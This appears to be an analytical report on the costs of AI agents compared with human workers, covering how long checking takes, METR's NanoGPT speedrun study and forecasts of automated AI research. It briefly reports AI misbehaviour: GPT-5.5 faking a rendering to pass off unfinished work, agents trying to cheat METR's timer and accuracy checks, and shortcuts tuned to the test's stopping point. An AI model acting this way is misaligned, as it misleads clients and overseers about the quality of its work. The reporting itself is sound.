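Earnings measure the value of the finished work at the prices people were paid, and don't account for the cost of running the model. Two agents that each complete $100,000 worth of jobs have the same score, even if one used $1,000 of computing and the other $150,000. Manus earned $1,720, but 240 attempts would have cost $7,200 if each had reached the $30 limit.

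Earnings have an advantage over a plain success rate because they give more weight to work that clients paid more for. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, since the projects it completed paid less than average. The weighting also makes the score less stable. The most expensive projects cost more than $10,000, so completing one would have raised Manus's earnings almost sevenfold.

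### How long checking takes

These two benchmarks provide rare measurements of how long people spend checking AI work, and the results are far apart.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to check a result | 109 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Average time for a person to do the work | 404 minutes | 28.9 hours |
| Checking as a share of doing | 27% | 0.7% |

Neither measurement is quite the time a customer would need. GDPval's graders had to compare several results and write detailed justifications, which probably made them slower. The freelance evaluators had the professional's finished work beside the agent's, and the testers asked them to take no more than 20 minutes. Most of the work they reviewed had also failed, and rejecting a corrupt file takes less time than approving a floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as agents' work becomes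 more complex. The 10% share assumed in earlier examples lies between the two measurements, but the true share for a given job could easily be several times higher or lower.

Checking costs more than running the model when it takes longer than

$$t = \frac{\text{model's bill}}{\text{reviewer's hourly pay}}$$

At $47 an hour, the 76 cents that GPT-5 cost per GDPval task would pay for about one minute of checking, so the 109-minute review cost over 100 times as much as the model. The $31 that Fable 5 cost per office task in AA-Briefcase would pay for about 40 minutes. An agent that spent the full $150 on a freelance project would cost as much as three hours of checking, so computing could well be the larger expense there. If the price of the same quality of work falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as in the benchmark records, the 40 minutes will shrink to between four and eight within a year.

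Having another model check the work doesn't yet solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would, and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the work it approved would have disappointed a client. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and seeing that it was malformed.

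People also get paid to repair AI work. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, cites a finding by The Guardian that listings for such jobs have risen by 87%. Freelancers complained that clients offered too little for this work, so the going rate may understate the labor a proper repair takes. The number of listings also doesn't show what share of AI work needs repair, since firms are using more AI overall.

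### What a market price includes

A price a client paid shows that the work was worth at least that much to them, unlike the hypothetical wage bill for Bun. If an agent completes a $633 freelance project for $100, a client who would otherwise have hired the freelancer saves $533, minus the cost of checking the work.

Market prices can change without a change in AI, though. Most prices in the Remote Labor Index are from the past five years, and Mazeika and colleagues didn't adjust them for inflation. AI may also change what freelancers can charge. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. If competition from agents halved the price of a logo, the cost ratio for logos would double even though the agents cost the same.

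Much work is also never offered to freelancers. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve teamwork or conversations with the client, and projects whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. An employee who knows a company's customers and systems may need only an hour for a task that the company would struggle to explain to an outsider. Such tasks have no market price, and the employee's wage for that hour is a poor guide to what an agent would need to do them.

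A professional's fee can also pay for someone to take responsibility. A client can refuse to pay a freelancer for bad work, and an engineer or lawyer may be liable for a serious mistake. A firm that uses an AI agent usually bears more of that risk itself, so the agent's cost and the professional's fee aren't quite comparable.

Finally, someone had to write the instructions that both benchmarks supply. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval prompts to 42% of their length, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it had difficulty inferring what was missing. At the median wage in GDPval, a manager who spends an hour writing a complete brief adds about $54 to the cost of a task, or 70 times what GPT-5 costs to run on it. A human expert would also need a brief, but an experienced colleague can often work from a shorter one.

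## Spending and results on AI research tasks

Much of AI research has no clear point at which a task is complete. Someone who spends a week trying to make a model train faster may gain 1%, 3%, or nothing, so the cost per success depends on how large a gain counts as a success.

Besides wages and tokens, research requires spending on experiments. People and agents both have to test their ideas by training models, and the processors for this can cost more than the wages or tokens. METR points out that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to test some changes to how a leading model learns.

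Successes on AI research tasks are also harder to repeat than successes in ordinary work. An agent that fixes a bug for $10 can fix a similar bug in another program for another $10. But once an agent has made a training program 1% faster, the next run has to find a different, harder improvement.

### Why larger budgets favored people

METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave agents and human experts the same open-ended problems in machine learning, and OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) asked them to reproduce published research. On both benchmarks, agents did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones. On RE-Bench, agents improved a lot when METR ran them several times and kept the best result, though they still fell short of the top experts, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh. (RE-Bench's cost comparison left out the price of the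 experiments.)

The models in those tests are old now, but the results raise a puzzle. If an agent achieves more with $1,000 than a person does, why can't a lab run it ten times and achieve more than people would with $10,000?

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. A person is slower but can reach the whole tree. Each apple is a possible improvement, and the share still on the tree is

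$$\text{apples left} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and searches ten times as fast per dollar as a person ($r_A = 1$ and $r_H = 0.1$, with spending in thousands of dollars).

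| Money spent | Apples found by the agent alone | Apples found by a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

Doubling the agent's budget from $1,000 to $2,000 adds only 9 points, and spending more than $5,000 adds almost nothing. The person catches up at about $5,100, which is the agent's expenditure horizon.

A lab does best by using both. Cunningham and Shetty show that it should spend on the agent first and switch to people when the agent's bill reaches

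$$\bar{x}_A = \frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda\,(r_A - r_H)}{(1-\lambda)\,r_H}$$

In the example, the agent has found a third of the apples by the time the lab has spent about $1,800. Finding them with people alone would have cost about $4,100. So few low apples then remain that the lab gets more from the next dollar by spending it on a person.

Halving the agent's running cost would raise its expenditure horizon in this example by less than $50. If the agent could reach 60% of the apples instead of 40%, the horizon would rise to about $9,200. The expenditure horizon therefore mainly measures which improvements an agent can find, and a large drop in running costs can leave it almost unchanged.

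Much of the support for the model comes from people who have used agents in research. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Karpathy said the gains were real but the work was not groundbreaking research. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that what agents could add to a well-optimized program is worth about a week of professional work. In another they put it at about a month, so their estimate is very rough.

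The model also assumes that human discoveries never enable agents to make new improvements and that people get no help from agents in their own work. If either assumption is wrong, agents contribute more than the model predicts.

### What a 1% speedup costs people

METR chose the NanoGPT speedrun to measure an expenditure horizon on a real problem because the speedrun has a long record of human progress. In this public contest, contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds, in 82 successive records. The model is tiny by commercial standards, but some of the ideas work on a larger scale. Muon, a training method that a contributor invented for the speedrun, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

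METR's July 2026 study estimated the cost of this progress in two ways. First, two contributors, who had set 25 of the records between them, recalled in interviews how long six records took. These took 142 hours in total for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Second, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the hours of work. Its estimates for the six records from the interviews were too low, so METR multiplied its estimates for all the records by 1.58. That gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

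By this method, all the human work on the speedrun took about 1,650 hours and was worth about $250,000. The first 1% cuts in training time cost about $200 each, because early contributors mostly brought in techniques that other researchers had already developed. From early 2025 the price stayed fairly steady and averaged about $2,400 per 1% cut. The remaining $200,000 or so of work reduced training time by 57%, which equals about 84 successive cuts of 1%.

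The six records vary widely around the average. One took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%, so the second took about 14 times as many hours per 1% gained. METR's correction factor is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 2.62.

METR's estimate also omits work that doesn't belong to any single record. One contributor spent roughly 500 hours over a year thinking about ideas and discussing them with others. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours an average record in the interviews took. A 1% speedup achieved by people could easily cost twice as much as METR assumed.

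### What agents found with $10,000

METR started six models from record 78, which trained the language model in 85.56 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 in tokens and processors over five days. Agents had tried to cheat in early versions of the test, so METR kept the timer and the accuracy check in files the agents couldn't edit. After the runs, METR timed every apparent improvement at least 40 more times.

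| Model | Speedup after retesting | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| GPT-5 | None | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |

The other two models fell in between, with horizons of at least $600.

Opus 4.8 gained about 1.3% on the speedrun with its first $3,300, as much as people would have gained for the same money. Its gains then nearly stopped, reaching about 1.5% at $10,000, when the same amount of human work should have produced about 4%. The $3,300 is only a little over 1% of what people had already put into the speedrun.

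Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on processors across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR blames its own scaffold for much of the agents' spending, because it gave them 32 processors around the clock and they ran many experiments, probably inefficiently.

A better scaffold would reduce the cost of running the agent but might not change its horizon much. At $2,500 per 1%, people could match Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement for $3,750. Opus 4.8's horizon therefore couldn't exceed $3,750 even if the agent were free to run, unless the savings also helped it find new improvements.

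### Lucky runs and brittle shortcuts

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but all of it disappeared on retesting. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was fast only by chance. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. If all had been equally fast, and each measurement had a typical random error of 0.2% (a figure made up for illustration), the best would have looked about 0.6% faster than average.

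The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made. Opus 4.8's best idea was to shorten the training schedule and give the final stage a larger share of it, for a gain of 0.6% to 0.8%. The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which gained about 0.4%.

Other changes helped mainly because timing stopped at a particular accuracy. For example, GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the model had almost reached that target. This gained about 0.5%, but the maintainer rejected it as too brittle. Much of the rest was small adjustments to settings, which would be less useful for training other models.

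In total, the maintainer would accept about 70% of the ideas. The acceptable ideas account for around 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, which amounts to speedups of 0.9% and 0.5%. People could have achieved those gains for about $2,250 and $1,250, so the horizons can't be higher than those amounts if only acceptable changes count. This is the fairer comparison, because the human price comes from records that the maintainer accepted. Similarly, METR's *Notes* page reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' bug fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

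The assumed price of human work matters even more. METR recalculated the horizons for three prices, still counting all the retested gains. (The speedups in the table follow from dividing each horizon by the price.)

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8's horizon | Speedup at that point | GPT-5.5's horizon | Speedup at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
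| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Opus 4.8's horizon varies 120-fold across the table. The $14,400 estimate is more than METR let any run spend, so it presumably depends on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more after $10,000. If a 1% speedup costs people $5,000, as the 500 hours of background thinking suggest it might, Opus 4.8's horizon would be about $7,000, twice the headline figure.

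The speedup at the horizon is more stable than the horizon itself, unless human progress is very cheap. Raising the price of human progress from $2,500 to $10,000 per 1% more than quadruples both agents' horizons but hardly changes their speedups. At $1,000 per 1%, however, people overtake both agents almost immediately, and GPT-5.5 comes out slightly ahead of Opus 4.8.

The result also depends on the starting record. Record 78 already contained a few improvements from earlier AI systems, so some of the easiest gains had already been made. But when METR tried a much older record, from November 2024, at least one model recognized the contest and reused improvements that people had made later. None of the models showed any knowledge of records after number 78.

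### Newer models and people who use agents

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. By mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* page had listed no NanoGPT runs with later models either.

The Decoder suggests that Opus 5 might do better, partly because Anthropic says it achieves similar performance with 26% fewer steps. In the apple-picking model, a saving of that size would barely lengthen the horizon. A better reason to expect progress is that newer models can solve problems that Opus 4.8 could not. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly all of them. Although games differ from research tasks, METR's horizons are probably too low for the best agents of late 2026.

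METR tested agents working alone, but most researchers work with them. A person could drop a brittle idea early and leave the tuning to the agent. METR expects the two together to do better than either alone if people use agents sensibly, though earlier research found that AI help sometimes makes people less productive. The best evidence would come from an experiment comparing researchers with and without AI help, but METR considers such an experiment difficult to organize.

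METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the main result was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but the study had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also doesn't show what each improvement cost, because it concerns speed.

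### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published success rates for tasks that its own researchers give to agents, most recently in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a November 2026 post. The Rundown AI gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
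| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

Because of this gap, the average success rate can rise even if agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and agents' success rates stayed at 79% for the first and 25% for the second. If training-run checks grew from 9% to 39% of all tasks, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 46%. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks at OpenAI did change, so both better agents and better choices about what to delegate could have contributed.

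OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains how the company measured success. An AI system classified the outcome of each task, and tasks were sorted by an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents failed at a higher share of those tasks than of the rest, the published success rates are too high. The same post found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. A researcher may get a good result from many tasks that don't count as unaided successes, but the time the researcher spends helping adds to the cost.

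In interviews, OpenAI's staff also criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about low-quality output. They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and Cunningham and Shetty had guessed that agents would struggle to improve it because tests there are slow and expensive. If the staff are right, agents can now contribute to more areas of AI research than they could in the spring.

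### What $2,400 a day pays for

In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI. In mid-August, OpenAI had put the median at just over $600. The median thus doubled twice in about two months, which fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen reports that top users reach $23,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

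The $2,400 is twice the $1,200 that a researcher would earn in an eight-hour day at METR's rate of $150 an hour. This comparison leaves out how much work the agents complete, so it doesn't show whether they are expensive. The next table covers the case where a researcher spends all $2,400 on two-to-four-hour tasks, 46% of which succeed. A person would need about three hours for such a task, which would cost $450 at the same wage.

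| Tasks delegated per day | Successes per day | AI cost per success | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | $1,304 | 290% |
| 12 | 5.5 | $435 | 97% |
| 40 | 18.4 | $130 | 29% |

With the same spending and success rate, agents could cost almost three times as much as people or less than a third as much. Researchers also use agents for short questions and long projects, so comparing costs on two-to-four-hour tasks would require knowing both the number of those tasks and their share of the spending.

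Measuring how long the agents run doesn't solve this problem. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but an agent that spends a day on a dead end raises that average as much as one that finds a useful result.

In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though the choice was hypothetical. If the six people left in a team of ten each used $2,400 of AI a day at list price, the agents would cost $14,400 a day. The team would break even if each of the four lost colleagues had cost $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 a year. Some AI researchers do cost that much, and OpenAI may run its models for far less than list price, so the trade could make sense.

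To find the cost per success, OpenAI would have to divide the full cost of one kind of task by the number of accepted results, as Friar, its chief financial officer, advises customers to do. For research, that cost would include experiments, tokens and people's time. A separate figure for each kind of task would keep a change in the mix of tasks from being mistaken for a change in the agents.

For improvements that vary in size, OpenAI could instead divide spending by the total gain that survives retesting and review. METR's study has enough data for a rough version of this calculation. A full $10,000 run of Opus 4.8 produced about 0.9% of acceptable speedup, so each 1% cost about $11,000, compared with $2,500 for people. Stopping the run at $3,300 would have reduced the cost per 1% to about $4,200, if the same share of the early gains was acceptable. Neither Opus figure includes the time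 the maintainer spent working out which changes to keep.

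## What the cost data imply for forecasts of automated AI research

Most forecasts of when AI will take over AI research extrapolate a measure of ability, such as the time horizon. They differ in how they treat the separate question of whether a lab could afford to use that ability. Some include a price limit in the milestone. Others leave price out but assume that a lab can run a huge number of agents, which is possible only if each one is cheap.

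### Milestones with a price limit

AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems soon automate AI research, sets the strictest cost limit. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the scenario's first milestone, the "superhuman coder", will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system that does all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using only 5% of its computing budget.

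Such agents would do at least 900 times as much coding as the engineers. If a company spends $C$ a year on computing and $W$ on its engineers' pay, the highest cost ratio that meets the definition is

$$\frac{0.05\,C}{900\,W}$$

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a company with that budget has 1,000 research engineers who cost $300,000 each (the staff numbers are invented). AI agents could then cost at most 0.7% as much as people doing the same work, about a quarter of the 3% found in METR's data.

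The "Automated Coder" milestone in the same group's later forecast, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is much easier to afford. The AI has to match what a company's human coders could do without AI, and it may use 5% of the company's computing. In the example, that share costs $2 billion and the engineers' wages are $300 million, so the AI could cost nearly seven times as much as the engineers and still qualify. A later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", must also match the best human researcher at choosing experiments, using 1% of the computing budget.

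In plainer terms, a company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This is close to what Ajeya Cotra calls "parity". On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she defines three milestones for any field of work:

- Adequacy: AI can make at least some progress with no people involved.
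- Parity: removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people.
- Supremacy: removing the people would speed progress up.

Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach parity a couple of years later. Her definition of parity has no price limit, but she expects labs to have effectively millions of researchers by then, instead of thousands. If each AI researcher cost 3% of a $300,000 salary, a million of them would cost $9 billion a year, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's computing bill. Her definition of supremacy does involve cost, since it depends on whether people contribute more than it costs to employ and coordinate them.

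*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines research as "automatable" when AI can, on its own and at the same cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. Companies might still employ people after that because of regulation or slow adoption.

A reader of the AI Futures Project suggested a milestone based only on spending, reached when a company's AI bill equals a certain fraction of its payroll. OpenAI may already have passed it, since its median researcher's daily AI use costs about twice their daily pay at list prices. High spending shows that a company values its agents, but the agents may still need the researchers.

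### What the forecasting models take as inputs

Some models are used to predict when a milestone will arrive, and others to assess whether AI progress would then speed itself up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and Cunningham and colleagues use the second kind.

| Model | Main inputs | Where cost enters |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025 | Time horizon, how fast it doubles, and the horizon a superhuman coder needs | A separate step for becoming 30 times cheaper and faster |
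| AI Futures Project, summer 2026 | AI's speedup of coding, AI companies' revenue, time horizon | A limit on the share of computing, and indirectly through revenue |
| Cunningham and colleagues | How much better models raise research productivity | Automation at equal cost, and limits on computing |
| Tadepalli | Time horizon, and how fast algorithms become more efficient | Research work done per unit of computing |

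Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that AI would take 6.9 months to go from matching human cost and speed to being 30 times cheaper and faster. That implies prices falling about 370-fold a year, far faster than the 5- to 10-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found on benchmarks. Lifland and Jurkovic then cut their estimate to 4 months, because agents in METR's tests were already 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average. At 5- to 10-fold a year, the rest of the price drop would take 6 to 13 months. The difference between these estimates is small compared with the uncertainty about how much ability is needed, since Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon a superhuman coder needs ran from one month to 1,200 years.

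By summer 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. If the speedup is $u$ today and must reach $U$, and the quantity $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait in months is

$$d \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speedup of 20. On these estimates, the required speedup is reached in 21 months, in spring 2028. Price isn't an input to the forecast, but it affects the speedup because engineers use agents less when each request is expensive.

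The group's revenue method is more sensitive to prices. The group notes that revenue at leading AI companies has grown tenfold for every 15 points on ECI, the index that combines many benchmarks, and extrapolates this trend to the revenue expected when coding is automated. But revenue is price times quantity, so a chip shortage that raised prices could look like progress toward that milestone. The group acknowledges that the method leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of computing that goes to customers.

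All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Its forecasts assume companies move as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out political delays.

### How long a new ability stays too expensive

Suppose AI first completes a task at $r$ times the cost of a person, and the cost of that task then falls by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years the cost ratio is $r/g^t$. It reaches 1, where AI and people cost the same, after

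$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

This is the affordability delay. The table uses the benchmark rates of 5- and 10-fold a year.

| First cost, relative to a person | Delay if cost falls 5-fold a year | Delay if cost falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | None |
| 2.9 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |

The first row is the median ratio in the reanalysis of METR's runs, and the second is Ord's estimate for o3. The forecasts differ mainly because Ord expects each new generation of models to start at a higher multiple of human cost.

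Suppose that the first cost of frontier tasks is now 3 times human cost and triples every year (both numbers are invented).

| When AI can first do the task | First cost, relative to a person | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 times | 0.5 to 0.7 years |
| In one year | 9 times | 1.0 to 1.4 years |
| In two years | 27 times | 1.4 to 2.0 years |
| In three years | 81 times | 1.9 to 2.7 years |

In general, if the first cost grows by a factor of $k$ a year relative to human cost, each year of progress in what AI can do takes

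$$1 + \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years to become affordable. With $k = 3$, that is between 1.5 and 1.7 years. METR's horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months, so affordable horizons would double every 5 to 6 months. Ord's view therefore implies a slower exponential trend with a growing lag, but affordable horizons would still get longer.

If the reanalysis is right, $k$ is about 1 and $r$ is far below 1, so cost adds no delay and a forecaster can use METR's trend without adjusting it. Even if the ratio of AI cost to human cost started tripling every year now, it would take more than three years to rise from 3% to 100%.

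Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* takes a position between the two. It agrees with Ord that harder tasks often need more steps, which users pay for each time they run a task, whereas a lab can spread the cost of training over many users. But it emphasizes how fast the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls.

The formula is least useful for open-ended research such as the NanoGPT speedrun, where the cost ratio $r$ depends on the budget. If an agent can't find a gain at any price, $r$ is infinite, and the wait depends on when a better model arrives.

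### From cheaper tasks to more research

A lab with a fixed budget can buy

$$\text{successful tasks} = \frac{\text{budget}}{\text{cost per success}}$$

A $10 million budget pays for 20,000 completed tasks at $500 per success, or 100,000 at $100. Progress would not necessarily increase fivefold, because many of the extra tasks may have little value.

Falling prices can also overstate how much more work a lab can do with the chips it already has. Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA prices fell 5.3-fold per year, but they attributed only about a 3-fold yearly fall to algorithms. A lab running its own models on its existing chips benefits only from the algorithmic part, so after a year its agents could do about three times as much work rather than five.

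Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed for the same work to a third, the world's chips could do roughly 15 times as much agent work of a given difficulty as a year earlier. That would be an overestimate if the 4.6-fold figure already includes some of the software improvements. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow.

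Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that token demand was growing around 10-fold a year, while inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold. It warned that the price of using the best models would rise, especially for agents, because they read so much text. Nvidia's newest chips could together produce about 20 billion output tokens a second from a large open model if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000, which is closer to an agent's work.

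If demand at constant prices kept growing 10-fold a year while capacity grew 4.6-fold, and each 1% rise in price reduced demand by 1%, token prices would have to rise about 2.2-fold a year to keep demand in line with capacity. The cost of a fixed task would then fall 2.3- to 4.6-fold a year, instead of 5- to 10-fold. A task that started at 10 times human cost would take 1.5 to 2.8 years to match human cost, instead of 1.0 to 1.4.

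So far, list prices show little sign of this. Anthropic cut its rate for cached text by 75% in September, four months after Epoch AI's warning. The demand estimate is also rough because it relies on total token counts, which don't distinguish small models from large ones.

A leading lab can also expand its computing power faster than the world's supply grows by outbidding other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold.

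Research agents use chips that a lab could otherwise use for training runs, experiments or paying customers. If every chip is busy, a researcher who uses $2,400 worth of tokens costs the lab up to $2,400 in lost sales, even if the electricity and hardware cost much less. If some chips would otherwise sit idle, the cost is closer to the running cost. Outsiders can't tell which applies, so they can't reliably convert OpenAI's published usage into dollars or a number of chips.

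### When experiments are scarce

Cheap research labor may achieve little if a lab lacks the chips to test its ideas. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips for experiments, and each idea takes 100 chips for a week to test. The lab can test only ten ideas a week, even if agents generate them for free.

Labor can make up for scarce chips to some extent. More thought might let researchers test an idea on 20 chips, or discard the bad ideas before testing them. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $C$ is the computing available for research and $L$ is research labor, both relative to today's level, a standard formula for research output is

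$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 C^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The next table keeps computing at today's level and increases only labor.

| Research labor | Easy to substitute (σ = 2) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | Impossible to substitute (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 100 times today's | 30 | 10 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 32 | 1 |

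The values in the columns are fairly close for a tenfold increase in labor but very far apart for a hundredfold increase. Data from a period when AI gave researchers modest help therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if research labor became almost free.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the case where $\sigma$ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, though at that speed a lab would do a year's worth of today's research in 12 days. Forethought quotes Epoch AI's argument that inputs in other industries are often hard to substitute, so the same may be true of AI research. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how easily the inputs to AI research can be substituted.

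One critic doubts that the formula works for such large changes. A formula that fits small changes around today's mix of labor and chips may fail when one of them grows a million-fold. If AI companies had their present staff but only one person with an abacus to do all their computing, a formula of this kind could imply that modern chips would speed up their progress only about fourfold, which is absurd.

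In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure $\sigma$ at leading labs. They found that labor and computing were strong substitutes in their baseline model. When they accounted for frontier experiments needing more and more computing, they found strong complements, with $\sigma$ close to 0. The data on wages and research computing are sparse, so the result depends mostly on the choice of model, which depends on whether a lab can learn what it needs from small experiments.

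*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates the effect with $\sigma = 1$ and a two-thirds weight on computing. Under these assumptions, doubling research labor raises research output by only 26%. This cuts the returns to research effort by a factor of about three, to below the level at which progress could keep accelerating without more chips. The paper proposes randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers to test this directly.

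In the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, accounting for the computing power used in experiments delayed the arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year. Once coding is automated in the model, making it cheaper matters less and less, and progress depends on choosing better experiments. In the project's summer 2026 update, Eli Lifland estimated that the best researchers get about four times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. An agent with such judgment could be worth a high price, since a cheap agent without it could waste scarce chips on bad ideas. The group also expects labs with plentiful AI labor to move toward research that needs fewer experiments, but its model doesn't include this shift.

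### Whether progress could sustain itself

Tadepalli's model concerns a different kind of substitution, between research tasks that AI can do and those it can't. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, the most research a lab could produce, relative to what its people could do alone, is

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

no matter how cheap its agents are. Here $\sigma$ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times the human output. At 90% it is about 370 times. When agents are already cheap, a lab gains more from an agent that can do new tasks than from a lower price on the old ones.

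Cheap agents still matter because a lab needs enough of them to get near the limit set by their capability. Tadepalli finds that progress can keep accelerating with fixed chips and staff only if AI becomes both more capable and more efficient fast enough. Each time total research effort doubles, the limit set by capability doubles an estimated 3.45 times, and the amount of AI labor the chips supply doubles an estimated 1.07 times. Both numbers need to be above 1, and the second barely is, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

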